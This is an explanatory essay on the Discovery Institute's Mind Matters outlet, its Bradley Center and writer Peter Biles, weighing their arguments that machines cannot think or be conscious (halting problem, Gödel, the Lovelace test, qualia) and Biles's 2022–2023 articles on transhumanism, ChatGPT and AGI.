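# Peter Biles and Mind Matters on AGI, superintelligence and conscious machines

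## Mind Matters, its publisher and Peter Biles's role

Mind Matters is an online outlet that carries news, commentary and podcasts about artificial and human intelligence. Its publisher is the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, a branch of the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. Peter Biles, a fiction writer and essayist from Oklahoma, has written and edited for the outlet, and his articles there on artificial intelligence date from 2022 onward. He doubts that AI will soon match the human mind and denies that computers can be conscious. Some other contributors go further and argue that no computer, however fast or well designed, could ever have a mind like ours.

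Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that matches human ability at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human in almost every field. The AI doom argument is that highly capable AI could kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Transhumanism is the movement to overcome human limits, including death, through technology.

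Materialists hold that everything, including the mind, is physical. Dualists hold that the mind or soul is not wholly physical. The neurologist Steven Novella, a materialist, wrote on the website of The NESS (2008), a skeptics' society, that materialists think the mind is the brain, while dualists think it is the brain plus something else, undefined. Not every dualist has religious reasons. Novella explains in The NESS's *B. Alan Wallace and Buddhist Dualism* (2008) that the philosopher David Chalmers thinks the brain causes the mind by entirely natural means but that consciousness does not reduce to brain function. Human exceptionalism is the view that humans differ in kind, not just in degree, from animals and machines. Intelligent design is the claim, which mainstream science rejects, that an intelligent cause best explains some features of life. Yulsman noted in *Finding God in Science*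 (2005) that its proponents at the Discovery Institute say they accept some evolution, but not that complex biological structures could evolve without a designer.

### The Bradley Center

The Discovery Institute announced the Bradley Center in June 2018 and launched it in Seattle on July 11. Mind Matters was already online and carried the announcement, *The Threat, Promise, and Limits of AI* (2018). The institute asked whether human beings are unique creatures with a purpose or "meat-clad robots" produced by chance through unguided evolution. It also raised more practical worries, including lost jobs, addictive products, privacy, and the physicist Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could bring catastrophe. The institute did not want to leave these questions to technology companies or to the media, which it accused of having an interest in scaremongering.

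Robert J. Marks, an engineering professor at Baylor University in Texas, has directed the center from the start. He edited a leading journal on neural networks from 1992 to 1997 and was the first president of the Neural Networks Council at the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers. In a letter offering his services as a lecturer, Marks (2026) wrote that AI will never possess emotions, creativity or understanding, a claim he also makes in his book *Non-Computable You*. The center's namesake, Walter Bradley, was also an engineer, at Texas A&M and Baylor, and co-wrote *The Mystery of Life's Origin* (1984). *Robert Marks Remembers ID and Tech Pioneer Walter Bradley*, an episode of the institute's podcast ID the Future, describes him as a pioneer of intelligent design.

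Mind Matters openly says on its *About* page that it writes about minds and machines "from a perspective that values the unique capabilities of human beings". The Bradley Center goes further in the mission statement on its *About the Center* page, promising to explore the benefits and challenges of AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". It adds that people know at a fundamental level that they are not machines, but that faulty thinking leads some to deny it. The center therefore treats as settled a question that philosophers and computer scientists still dispute, and sees persuading the public as part of its job.

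Readers provide at least some of the funding for Mind Matters through donations to the Bradley Center, which supports the site. Mind Matters closed 2020 and 2022 with appeals for these donations. The center also commissions and funds books and papers, provided that they "advance the Center's main themes and goals". That condition is normal for a think tank with a mission, but it means a book from the center is unlikely to argue that machines can think.

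The link to the intelligent design movement has lasted. In August 2026 the institute's intelligent design podcast ran *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026), an episode from its "sister podcast", Mind Matters News. The following month it ran another, *Angus Menuge* (2026), in which Marks and a co-host discussed the soul and the limits of AI with a philosopher from Concordia University Wisconsin.

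### Peter Biles

Biles's background is in literature. He grew up in Ada, Oklahoma, graduated from Wheaton College in Illinois in 2019 and took a master's degree in creative writing at Seattle Pacific University, according to his biography at Salvo, a magazine that lists 52 articles by him. He was an editorial intern at the magazine Plough in the summer of 2019. His first novel, *Hillbilly Hymn*, came out in 2022. By January 2026 he had published a second, *Through the Eye of Old Man Kyle*, and two story collections, and had begun a PhD in creative writing at Oklahoma State University, according to his entry in the Scissortail Creative Writing Festival's *2026* (2026) biographies. Sidestack's *Battle the Bard*, a directory entry for his newsletter, lists a fifth book, *What the Tree Saw* (2026).

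The Scissortail Creative Writing Festival's *2025* (2025) biographies list Biles as a teacher of English composition at East Central University and Seminole State College, and an author note at Mind Matters describes him as an adjunct professor at Oklahoma Baptist University. His degrees are in writing, and he covers AI as a cultural critic rather than an engineer. His article list on Mind Matters' *Peter Biles* page, which runs to mid-2026, includes as much about smartphones, reading and the state of colleges as about computer science.

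In December 2025, the author note beneath Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don't Want "Super AI"* listed two titles for Biles. The heading was "Writer and Editor, Center for Science & Culture", which is the institute's intelligent design arm and a separate program from the Bradley Center. The text below it described him as a writer and editor for Mind Matters. He may not have held these titles when the article appeared, because Mind Matters updates its author notes. For example, a 2020 article by another contributor now carries a note about a book from June 2025. The note therefore shows that Biles had both titles by late 2025, but not when he took up either.

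Biles is best described as a regular writer who also edits, and there is no sign that he sets the outlet's policy. Neither the note nor the outlet's About page lists him as managing editor. The About page credits Denyse O'Leary, a science journalist, with editing the written site.

### The case against the institute

Most criticism of the Discovery Institute concerns biology. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), a federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled that a school board could not bring intelligent design into biology classes because it is religious, not scientific. Part of the evidence came from drafts of the textbook *Of Pandas and People*. According to a University of Waikato blog, in 1987 its editors replaced "creationists" with "design proponents" in a creationist draft, but in one place they left the hybrid "cdesign proponentsists". The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne,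 on his blog Why Evolution Is True, calls the ruling the final blow to intelligent design. He says the institute has since changed tactics and now concentrates on publicizing supposed problems with evolution.

Critics also point to the "Wedge" document, a strategy paper from the late 1990s that set out goals for what is now the Center for Science and Culture. The philosopher Barbara Forrest quotes one of them, "to defeat scientific materialism" along with its moral and cultural effects. She sees a campaign to undo the secular character of public education and eventually of American government. Coyne writes that after 25 years the institute has met none of its 20-year goals. The institute says it opposed the Dover board's policy, and it has described the Wedge as an early fund-raising proposal.

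The Wedge helps to explain why an intelligent design organization would open an AI center, although neither it nor the ruling concerns computers. If the mind is wholly physical, it is natural to suppose that another physical system, perhaps a computer, could have a mind too. Anyone who wants to defeat materialism has a reason to resist that conclusion.

The same premise appears across Mind Matters. According to the subtitle of its article *Kenneth Miller on Consciousness and Evolution* (2023), human reason and free will did not evolve, since material processes generate neither. The article attacks Miller, a biologist who is Catholic and not a materialist, so the outlet's position is considerably narrower than belief in God. O'Leary, the outlet's editor, has co-written a book arguing that the soul exists. Biles shares the premise, wagering in a recent article that no computer system can generate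 a soul.

Affiliation probably affects Biles's choice of sources too, though less than a critic might expect. In *AI as Refashioned Religion* (2023), he borrows most of his case from a Vox article by the journalist Sigal Samuel, who compared AI developers to priests. He relies on Wesley J. Smith, a frequent Mind Matters contributor, for the claim that transhumanism and Christianity contradict each other. The article presents a secular and a Christian critic of Silicon Valley, but no transhumanist reply to either.

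### Shallit, Egnor and the Bradley Center

Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist and longtime critic of intelligent design, criticized the center itself two months after its launch. In *I Did Warn You* (2018), on Freethought Blogs, he wrote that people "with a religious axe to grind" had started it and that its staff knew little about the field. The second charge is unfair to Marks, whatever one thinks of his conclusions. It is a stronger criticism of Shallit's immediate target, Michael Egnor, a neurosurgeon who had written a column for Mind Matters on machine learning.

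Egnor had told a parable about a book that readers keep opening at the same pages. The binding cracks there, and the next reader finds those pages more easily. Egnor thought the book had plainly not learned what its readers need, and he thought the same of computers. Shallit objected that a book only stores information, whereas a computer processes it. He said a computer must at least compare values and use the result to determine its next step, and a cracked binding does neither. He also pointed out that Egnor had not defined "mind" or "learn". Egnor had described machine learning as a process in which repeated use strengthens some outcomes and suppresses others, and Shallit said human learning works in just that way.

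In his reply, *Machines really can learn!* (2018), in Mind Matters, Egnor said that the gap between a book and a computer was the point of the analogy. He argued that even a very crude object can become a better tool with use, as his childhood baseball glove had, and nobody thinks the glove learned anything. He then defined learning as the acquisition of new knowledge, which only creatures with minds can do. This answers the complaint about definitions, but it makes whether a machine can learn depend entirely on whether it can have a mind, which the glove example does not help to establish.

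Egnor and Shallit continued the argument two years later. Egnor had claimed that every thought is about something, while computation has no meaning of its own. Shallit offered counterexamples. A mathematics program asked for the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on forever returns π²/6, which he took to be meaningful. He also argued that weather forecasts would not be so accurate if the computations behind them were meaningless. Egnor (2020), in *Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist, doesn't know how computers work*, answered that all the meaning comes from the people who write the program and read the result. He argued that Shakespeare and his readers understand *Hamlet* but the ink and paper do not, and that stones spelling "S O S" on a beach after a storm mean nothing unless somebody put them there.

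This is a better argument than the one about the glove, and Shallit's examples do not refute it, since a forecast could be accurate even if only people understand it. But Egnor assumes, without showing, that the meaning in a human brain comes from somewhere physical processes cannot reach. One of his illustrations is also out of date. He wrote that a word processor can tell "lie" (recline) from "lie" (deceive) only if programmers have built in a response to context. Today's language models learn the difference from examples of text, without a programmer writing a rule for the word. Egnor could still say that the text came from human minds, but that is a different point from the one he made.

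Shallit has a separate quarrel with Marks. In 2014 he asked Marks for the calculation behind a claim that a picture of Mount Rushmore contains more information than a picture of Mount Fuji. Shallit (2023) lists his repeated requests over the next seven years and reports no response. The claim is part of the debate over intelligent design, and the lack of a response counts against Marks in that debate but has little bearing on what computers can do.

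A researcher who applies machine learning to biology, chemistry and medicine had what he called a split reaction to the center when it launched. In the Peaceful Science forum post *The Discovery Institute's Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, he worried that the institute would bring its old fights into his field. But he also thought that AI raised questions of value on which the institute might contribute something useful, even without deep technical knowledge.

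His post and Shallit's show two ways of treating the institute's record. That record is a fair reason to check the outlet's scientific claims and to ask which evidence an article omits, but it cannot make an argument about AI false. Marks credits much of his thinking to *The Emperor's New Mind* by the physicist Roger Penrose, who reached his view of computers without relying on intelligent design. The reasoning should be judged the same way whichever of them presents it.

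Biles appears to have drawn no published criticism for his writing on AI. Forrest wrote about the institute's campaign in schools. Shallit criticized the center, Egnor and Marks, and Biles was still an undergraduate when *I Did Warn You* appeared. Coyne took up the subject again in June 2026 with *ID advocate Michael Egnor defends free will, misleads his audience* (2026), on Why Evolution Is True, but there he criticized Egnor and the institute over free will and the soul.

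## Why Mind Matters says machine intelligence has limits in principle

Some of the doubts about AI on Mind Matters concern current systems. Gary Smith, an economist who writes for the outlet, argues that language models fail at decisions that need judgement under uncertainty. This is an empirical claim. Smith would be wrong about a new model that made such decisions as well as experienced people do, and his argument doesn't rule out such a model.

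Marks and several of his colleagues make the stronger claim that machines face a limit in principle, one that no increase in data, computing power or better design could remove. No list of failures can establish this, because the next machine might succeed. Defenders of the claim therefore turn to mathematics and philosophy, usually beginning with a result that Alan Turing, the British founder of computer science, published in 1936.

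### The halting problem

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a person or machine can follow without making any choices. Some algorithms finish and others run forever. Winston Ewert, a computer scientist who worked with Marks at Baylor, gives a simple example on ID the Future. If step one is to dance a jig and step two is to go back to step one, the dancing never ends. If step two is to repeat the jig a thousand times, it does. The halting problem asks for a single algorithm that can examine any program at all and always tell correctly whether it will finish. No such algorithm exists, and the proof is short:

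1. Suppose that the algorithm does exist, and call it H. Given any program and an input, H correctly predicts whether the program will halt.
2. Use H to build another program, D. D takes the text of a program, runs H to predict what that program would do with its own text as input, and then does the opposite. If the prediction is "halts", D loops forever. If the prediction is "loops forever", D halts.
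3. Give D its own text. If H predicts that D will halt, D loops forever. If H predicts that D will loop forever, D halts.
4. Either way H is wrong about D, which contradicts the first step. Doing the opposite of a prediction is trivial to program, so the fault must lie in the assumption that H exists.

This limit applies to every algorithm on every computer, no matter how fast, but it does not show that people are exempt. To be exempt, a person would have to judge correctly whether every possible program halts, and people can't. Ewert's example is Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 88 is the sum of 17 and 71. A simple program can check the even numbers in order and stop at the first exception. Anyone who could tell whether that program halts would know whether the conjecture is true, which nobody knew when Ewert spoke.

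Marks nevertheless argues from the theorem to a claim about humans. In a podcast transcript from Mind Matters (2022), he says that since some things are beyond computers, one has to ask whether humans do anything non-computable. He answers that they do, and names love, empathy, understanding, sentience and creativity. Salvo's *Cannot Compute* argues the same way, starting from Kolmogorov complexity, the smallest size to which a file can be compressed. No algorithm can work this out for every file. The article then lists creativity, sentience and understanding as "three more" non-computable attributes of humans. But people can't work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every file either, so the example gives no reason to think that people have powers computers lack.

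The computer scientist William Rapaport makes the general objection in *Will AI Succeed?*, his half of a planned debate book with the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord. He argues that computability is a mathematical notion, so only a mathematical or logical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable. Logicians accept the proof that the halting problem is not computable, but no such proof about any part of thinking has won the same acceptance.

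Angus Menuge, the philosopher who discussed the soul with Marks in September 2026, makes a more modest version of the argument. He concedes on ID the Future that people often can't tell whether they are in an infinite loop, but says that when they can, they stop, whereas a computer needs something external to interrupt it. He would change his mind if a machine recognized a loop and broke out of it with no added code. Programmers can include a check from the outset that notices when a program has returned to an earlier state, which means a deterministic program will repeat forever. This check catches some loops and misses others, as people do. Menuge could reply that the program still doesn't understand what it has detected, but that would be an argument about understanding that doesn't depend on loops.

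### Gödel, Lucas and Penrose

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas offered a mathematical argument that minds surpass machines. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) wrote that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel seemed to him to disprove mechanism, the view that minds are machines. Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies more directly to computers, but in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained that Gödel's theorem gave him "something more".

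Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct, within any consistent system capable of simple arithmetic, a formula that in effect means "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove the formula, it could also prove that the formula is provable, which is the opposite of what the formula states. A consistent system therefore can't prove the formula, so the formula is true. Lucas argued that every machine is a formal system in physical form. He thought that for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine can't prove but that "we can see to be true". He concluded that no machine could be an adequate model of the mind.

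The physicist Roger Penrose later revised the argument. According to a summary in Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, his version starts by supposing that some formal system F captures all of a person's reasoning. The person knows that this reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that the person is F. The person therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, so the supposition was wrong.

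The weak point in both versions is that the person has to know the system is consistent. Without that knowledge, the person can show only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and a computer can prove that too. When the system is supposed to be the person's own mind, the person has to know that their own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this sort can prove its own consistency, so if people were such systems, they would be in the same position as the machine. People's record gives no reason to think they do better. The logician Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were secure until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

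The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists consistency first among the objections. In a later defense, Lucas complained that most critics had not read him or Penrose carefully, and he counted Gödel as an ally. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He favored the first option but did not think his theorem proved it.

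Even if Penrose were right, his view would only partly support Mind Matters' position. He thinks the brain uses some non-computable physical process, which would put minds beyond today's computers but not beyond every machine an engineer could build.

### The Lovelace test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci argued in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001) that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, rewards tricks. They proposed an alternative named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions to originate anything".

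According to a note to Marks in *Machines with Minds?*, an artificial agent passes if and only if it produces some output, it does so through processes it can repeat and not through a hardware fluke, and neither its designer nor anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it did so. Surprising the designer is not enough, because the designer may work out the explanation later.

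An experiment by Marks and a colleague for the US Office of Naval Research shows the difference. They simulated a closed room in which "bullies" hunted "dweebs", and had a program search for the rules of behavior that would keep the last dweeb alive longest. In the winning strategy, one dweeb led all the bullies in circles while the others huddled in a corner, and when it died, another took over. Nobody had programmed self-sacrifice, but the program still failed the test because its designers could explain the result. The search had tried a great many strategies and kept the one with the best score, as they intended.

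Riedl's *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) reports critics' complaint that the test is impossible to pass because anyone who can build a system can, given enough time, also explain its output. An opposite worry, at least as serious, is that modern neural networks may pass too easily because their developers often can't explain a particular output. Bringsjord anticipated this objection in a conversation with Marks recorded in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020). He replied that Go and lane-keeping are mathematically simple tasks, and that people know what function the machine is learning even if they can't follow how it learns. This is a reasonable point about creativity, but it adds a condition that the original test does not contain.

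Marks and Bringsjord don't agree on what would pass, either. Marks wrote that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, would pass if it won at Parcheesi or engaged Sedol in trash talk without additional programming. He suggested checkers to Bringsjord, who called that mere problem-solving. Bringsjord wanted a good novel, with proof that nobody had stored any of it in the machine beforehand.

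Riedl's own version leaves out the question of explanation. A judge names a type of work and sets any conditions that an average person could meet, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and his girlfriend saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The judge can keep adding conditions until the machine fails. In 2014 no story generator could pass, but language models now routinely handle requests like this one. Riedl set no score at which a machine counts as intelligent.

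By September 2026 Marks thought that programs might have become too complex for the Lovelace test. On ID the Future he proposed famous open problems in mathematics instead, including the Riemann hypothesis and Goldbach's conjecture. He said he would reassess AI if it solved one without human intervention, but that this wasn't going to happen. Such a test can only show what a machine has done so far, so failing it would not establish a limit in principle.

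### Marks's non-computable human

Marks tries to supply that limit in his book *Non-Computable You*. In an excerpt, *Why You Are Not — and Cannot Be — Computable* (Marks, 2022), he argues that computers can only run algorithms, so they can't do anything non-algorithmic, whereas people do non-algorithmic things every day. One of his examples is biting into a lemon. You can describe the taste to a man born without taste or smell, but you can't give him the experience. Marks argues that the same is true of software, and that a computer simulating the pain he felt when a doctor set his broken wrist wouldn't feel it. Philosophers call such experiences qualia, and Marks concludes that "qualia are not computable".

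The lemon example shows that a description of a taste is not a taste, but it doesn't show that taste is non-algorithmic. If surgeons could give the man working taste buds and nerves, he would taste the lemon without anyone describing it to him. The dispute is over whether an electronic system could do what those nerves and the brain behind them do, which the example doesn't settle.

The word "computable" also changes meaning during the argument. In Turing's sense, it applies to problems with definite inputs and correct outputs. Pain isn't a problem of this kind, so no theorem about computability covers it. In *Non-Computable You*, a summary of his lecture on the book, Marks (2026) compares the limits of AI to the impossibility of trisecting an angle with only a compass and straightedge. Mathematicians proved that impossibility by specifying which lengths the two tools can construct and showing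 that the required lengths aren't among them. But Marks gives no comparable proof for emotions, creativity or understanding.

Marks's case on creativity has a further difficulty, because he says that all mathematical proofs are algorithmic, since they proceed step by step from axioms. Discovering a proof takes more than checking one, as he could fairly reply, but a computer could in theory find any proof that exists by listing every possible proof in order of length and checking each in turn. The search would usually take far too long to be useful, though better methods can reduce this practical obstacle. If discovering proofs counts as creative, that kind of creativity is computable.

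### Dembski on AGI as an idol

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher with posts at the Bradley Center and the institute's intelligent design arm, makes the broadest case. In *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, he calls AGI "inherently unattainable" and says that its enthusiasts worship a human creation at the expense of humanity and of God. He sets a high bar for AGI, which he says must match and then exceed *all* human cognitive ability.

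Much of his evidence is about AI's current weaknesses. He calculates that a child who heard 200 words a minute, day and night, would hear about a billion words by age ten, while GPT-4 learned from hundreds of billions. He also argues that AI is still tied to particular domains, since chess programs don't play Minecraft and Tesla's driving data won't teach a computer to fly a helicopter. These were fair observations, but neither is a limit in principle. For example, a machine that needs more data than a child may still learn the task.

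The point about domains has not held up well. In the 2021 Mind Matters podcast *Artificial General Intelligence*, Marks compared the search for AGI to the alchemists' search for a homunculus, a tiny person made in a test tube. His guest Justin Bui, who had just finished a doctorate in Marks's group, said that entries in programming competitions were becoming more specialized. Five years later, Menuge told Marks that language models now bring several domains together, and Marks did not object.

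Dembski's argument from what he calls the "oracle problem" is more ambitious. In computer science, an oracle is an outside source of answers that an algorithm could not produce for itself. Dembski claims that people are the oracles for language models, which would decline without a steady supply of new human material. He cites an experimental paper, *The Curse of Recursion*, which found that models trained on the output of other models gradually lose the rarer features of the original data. He also argues mathematically that a neural network works in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, so everything it produces is a blend of what is already there, and it "can't output anything fundamentally new".

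The mathematical reason fails. People keep writing new books in English even though its alphabet is fixed. Neural networks also transform their inputs in ways that go well beyond averaging. The experimental finding is real, but it concerns models that learn from unfiltered machine output. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that Dembski himself uses as an example, became better at chess and Go by playing millions of games against itself, with no new human games. Dembski replies that games have clear measures of success. That is true, and it means that a system needs some reliable way to tell good results from bad. People can provide this, but so can the rules of chess or a program that checks proofs.

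Dembski thinks people need oracles too. He compares humans to radios that receive music from elsewhere, and suggests that quantum physics leaves room for information from "transcendent sources". As evidence, he quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who solved a problem as he stepped onto a bus, with no sense of having worked toward the answer. Unconscious thought could also explain this. Dembski considers that explanation but rejects it, because he thinks Poincaré's experience of discovery was very different from running a program until it yields an answer. But people are unaware of much of what their brains do, so how a discovery feels is weak evidence of where it came from.

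It is hard to say what would persuade him. He predicts that people will use AI to fake AGI, and he told Michael Egnor in Mind Matters' *Debunking the Hype of Artificial General Intelligence* that doctored videos of a robot playing table tennis already show how. Such fakes do exist, but anyone who expects them can also dismiss a real success as fake.

### Consciousness and *Minding the Brain*

Dembski makes a stronger case about consciousness. He adapts a thought experiment from the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, who imagined walking through a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that push one another. Dembski imagines a world full of doors, where an open door stands for one and a closed door for zero. If people opened and closed them in the right order, the doors would carry out an algorithm. He finds it absurd to suppose that this would let the doors enjoy a glass of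 wine with someone they love.

Functionalists disagree, holding that a state is mental because of the job it does, not the material it is made of. On this view, pain is the state that injury normally causes and that leads to distress, wincing and efforts to make it stop. Anything with the right internal organization, including a computer, could therefore be in pain. Functionalists reply to Leibniz that a visitor to an enlarged brain would find only cells exchanging chemicals, yet people with brains think. They give a similar answer to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following a rulebook. The man is only one part of the system, they say, and a part need not understand what the whole understands.

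These replies show that the thought experiments don't settle the matter. They don't show that functionalism is true, because it remains unclear why doing the right job should feel like anything. Here Mind Matters has a serious argument that machines may never be conscious, and many people who reject its views on evolution would take it seriously. But the argument lends little support to the claim that AGI is unattainable, because a machine could do everything a physicist does without feeling anything.

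In 2023, the Discovery Institute's own press published the fullest version of the outlet's dualist case, *Minding the Brain*, a collection whose editors included Menuge and Marks. Menuge (2025) developed the case further in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, published in the journal *Religions*. He lists five powers that he thinks machines lack: insight into why something is true, awareness of where one's own thinking leads, free will, a grasp of necessary truths, and the creativity to overturn old assumptions, as Einstein did with space and time. He thinks these limits apply to any purely physical system that learns, including brains, so he concludes that only something immaterial could have such powers.

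Menuge's most distinctive argument is about necessary truths. He says a physical system can learn only from what has happened to it, and a billion heads in a row don't prove that the next toss must be heads. But people, he says, can see that if A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C. Yet computers don't have to learn logic from repeated examples. A proof-checking program applies rules that hold in every case. Menuge accepts that a machine can act in accordance with logic but denies that it grasps why the rules must hold. He says people grasp this by simply perceiving abstract truths, but he doesn't explain how an immaterial soul would do so. Without that explanation, it is hard to see why a soul could do this if a brain can't.

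He also proposes a test of insight. Once people understand that two plus two is four, he says, nothing anyone tells them will change their minds, whereas developers can retrain a language model on bad data until it no longer follows the rule. But retraining changes the model's internal connections, so it resembles brain damage more than argument, and brain damage can also leave people unable to do arithmetic.

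### Ewert's sophisticated algorithm

Ewert also wrote a chapter for *Minding the Brain*, in which he separates conscious experience from problem-solving. He agrees with Marks about experience, because he thinks computation is just mathematics and a formula can't be conscious. But unlike Marks, he thinks human reasoning, including mathematics, could well be the work of a very sophisticated algorithm. He told ID the Future that he probably disagrees on this with many of the book's other contributors. He said they tend to compare people with the best existing algorithms, when the question is whether people surpass every algorithm that could exist.

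Ewert cites the limits of human ability as part of his evidence. Mathematicians have tried to find the largest numbers that very short computer programs can describe. They succeeded with the shortest programs but got stuck as the number of candidates grew. Ewert thinks this looks like an algorithm reaching its limits.

Ewert still believes in a limit in principle, but a different one. Many intellectual problems, such as Goldbach's conjecture, can be restated as questions about whether some program halts. Ewert therefore treats human intelligence as a partial halting detector, one that judges many programs correctly but not all. Turing's proof shows that no such detector can correctly judge itself. Ewert infers that a detector can verify only detectors less sophisticated than itself, and hence that no intelligence can build a greater one. He expects AI to come ever closer to human ability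 without passing it, and he expects that the "singularity", in which machines design ever smarter machines, will never arrive.

Ewert says that this conclusion is essentially his own and that few people have noticed it. The conclusion is flawed because people can build something without proving that it works. A very simple program can list every possible program, eventually including ones far more sophisticated than itself. It can't pick out the good ones, but engineers can often do that by testing. The people who built the best chess programs could not have verified each move, but they didn't need to because they could see which programs won.

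Like Marks, Ewert has made a prediction that events could refute, and he agreed that a singularity would change his mind. He also draws the theological conclusion that if only a greater intelligence can create a lesser one, something greater than people must have created them, and the chain of creators must end with one that is not an algorithm. This argument depends on the same mistaken step from verifying to building.

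## Biles on AGI, conscious machines, transhumanism and AI doom, 2022 to 2024

Biles wrote about these subjects in short articles. In most of them, he quoted a paragraph or two from a news site or an essay he had just read and responded to it. He focused on what people hope to get from machines and what they might lose, and left the mathematical case against thinking machines to colleagues such as Marks.

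### Transhumanism as a new god

In October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Biles published *Technology as the New God, Before Whom All Others Bow* in Mind Matters. He was responding to an article by Joe Allen, a critic of transhumanism, who called the movement a "techno-religion". Allen described three ways transhumanists hope to escape death. Gene editing might keep the body alive past 120. Surgeons might replace failing organs with mechanical ones, and eventually replace a dying brain's neurons bit by bit with artificial ones. Or people might move their minds onto computers.

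Biles argues that people who reject God still long to live forever, so they ask technology for the eternal life that Christians expect as a gift from God. He thinks "it won't work", because no genetic or digital technique can reproduce a human person. He writes that people are "embodied souls", or "incarnations", a word he takes from the philosopher Roger Scruton. In his view, merging with a machine would compromise the soul and so destroy what the person hoped to save.

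This objection works best against mind uploading. According to the encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism* (Farman, 2022), transhumanists think the mind reduces to brain chemistry and, beneath that, to information. If they are right, a computer with the right information could hold the mind, but if a person is a soul joined to a body, it would hold only a record. Biles states the second view without defending it, which gives a committed transhumanist no reason to accept it. He could have raised some of the same doubts without appealing to a soul, since even a materialist may wonder whether a digital copy would be the same person, especially if the original were still alive.

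The objection has little force against gene therapy. Someone whose treated cells lasted 150 years would still have a body and, if Biles is right, a soul. Here he worries instead about who would qualify for treatment and who could afford it. He also cites Iceland, which he says claimed to have eradicated Down syndrome when it had aborted every affected fetus. This is an exaggeration, because although nearly all women there who learn of the diagnosis end the pregnancy, one or two children with the condition are still born each year. A few months later Biles returned to life extension in *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?*, about Altos Labs, a company that hopes to reverse disease by rejuvenating cells and whose backers include Jeff Bezos.

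### ChatGPT and the missing author

Biles took ChatGPT seriously when it appeared, but he objected that it would not make students better thinkers. He began his report on the launch by noting that AI was "making great strides", and the subtitle of his article on cheating said that the new bot would "only get better from here". One student in that article had used it on two final exams and got an A on both.

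Biles had a different objection to machine-written literature. In an essay for Salvo, which Mind Matters (2023) summarized, he argued that literature always involves one person speaking to another, and that when a computer writes, nobody is speaking because it has no personal consciousness. He cited Marks's *Non-Computable You* in support. By that autumn he had added spiritual longing to the traits he said no programmer could put into a computer.

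Better software cannot refute the argument about literature. If a story counts as literature only when a person wrote it, a machine's novel is not literature, even if no reader can tell the difference. But because the argument depends only on who wrote the story, it can't be used to predict how well a machine might write or what else it might do.

### What Altman means by "better"

Mind Matters criticized OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, twice in the first half of 2023. It is not certain that Biles wrote either article, though both follow his usual method and start from stories on Futurism, a technology news site. *Time for Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) called Altman's ambition to build AGI "simply delusional" and quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who thought that OpenAI's products were already harming privacy, artists and the supply of reliable information.

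Mind Matters published the second article, *Artificial General Intelligence is the Answer, says OpenAI CEO*, in May. The article agreed with Futurism's Maggie Harrison that AGI was still entirely theoretical, and complained that Altman promised a wonderful future on some days and sounded like a prophet of doom on others. It also cited the mathematician John Lennox on the difficulty of programming a machine to act ethically, and ended by asking what Altman meant by "better".

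Altman had given part of an answer. In an essay for OpenAI that February, he said he expected benefits including greater abundance, faster economic growth and new scientific knowledge. In 2021 he had proposed taxing large companies and land to pay every adult a yearly share of the proceeds. He was less clear about who would decide what AGI was for, or how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. OpenAI's mission leaves the same questions open. Stanford eCorner's introduction to *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), a conversation with Altman, describes that mission as building general-purpose AI "that benefits all humanity".

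The charge of inconsistency is weaker. Altman told an interviewer in January 2023 that the worst case was "lights out for all of us", but he could believe this and still expect great benefits if things went well. It would have been fairer to ask why he was building the technology despite that risk.

Lennox's concern about ethics is more serious than the May article makes it sound. The article says that technology is only as good or bad as its programmers. But developers train a language model and then test how it behaves, rather than writing its behavior line by line, so even well-meaning programmers can produce a system that behaves badly.

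AGI was indeed theoretical in May 2023, and many people with no connection to the Discovery Institute were making the same point. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy think tank, warned that breathtaking results on some tasks can mislead people into expecting humanlike intelligence. Its example was self-driving cars, where huge investments had "yet to pay off". Such doubts don't depend on a theory of the soul, but they can go out of date. Driverless taxis, for example, now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

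### Salvation, doom and religion

Biles gives his own view of the promises and warnings in *AI as Refashioned Religion*, which Mind Matters published in September 2023. He drew on a Vox article in which Sigal Samuel traced Silicon Valley's hopes to medieval Catholics, who valued invention because it reflected God as a maker, and to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit. Teilhard thought that evolution, aided by technology, would bring about the kingdom of God. He expected humans and machines to merge, intelligence to explode, and human consciousness to unite with the divine at what he called the omega point.

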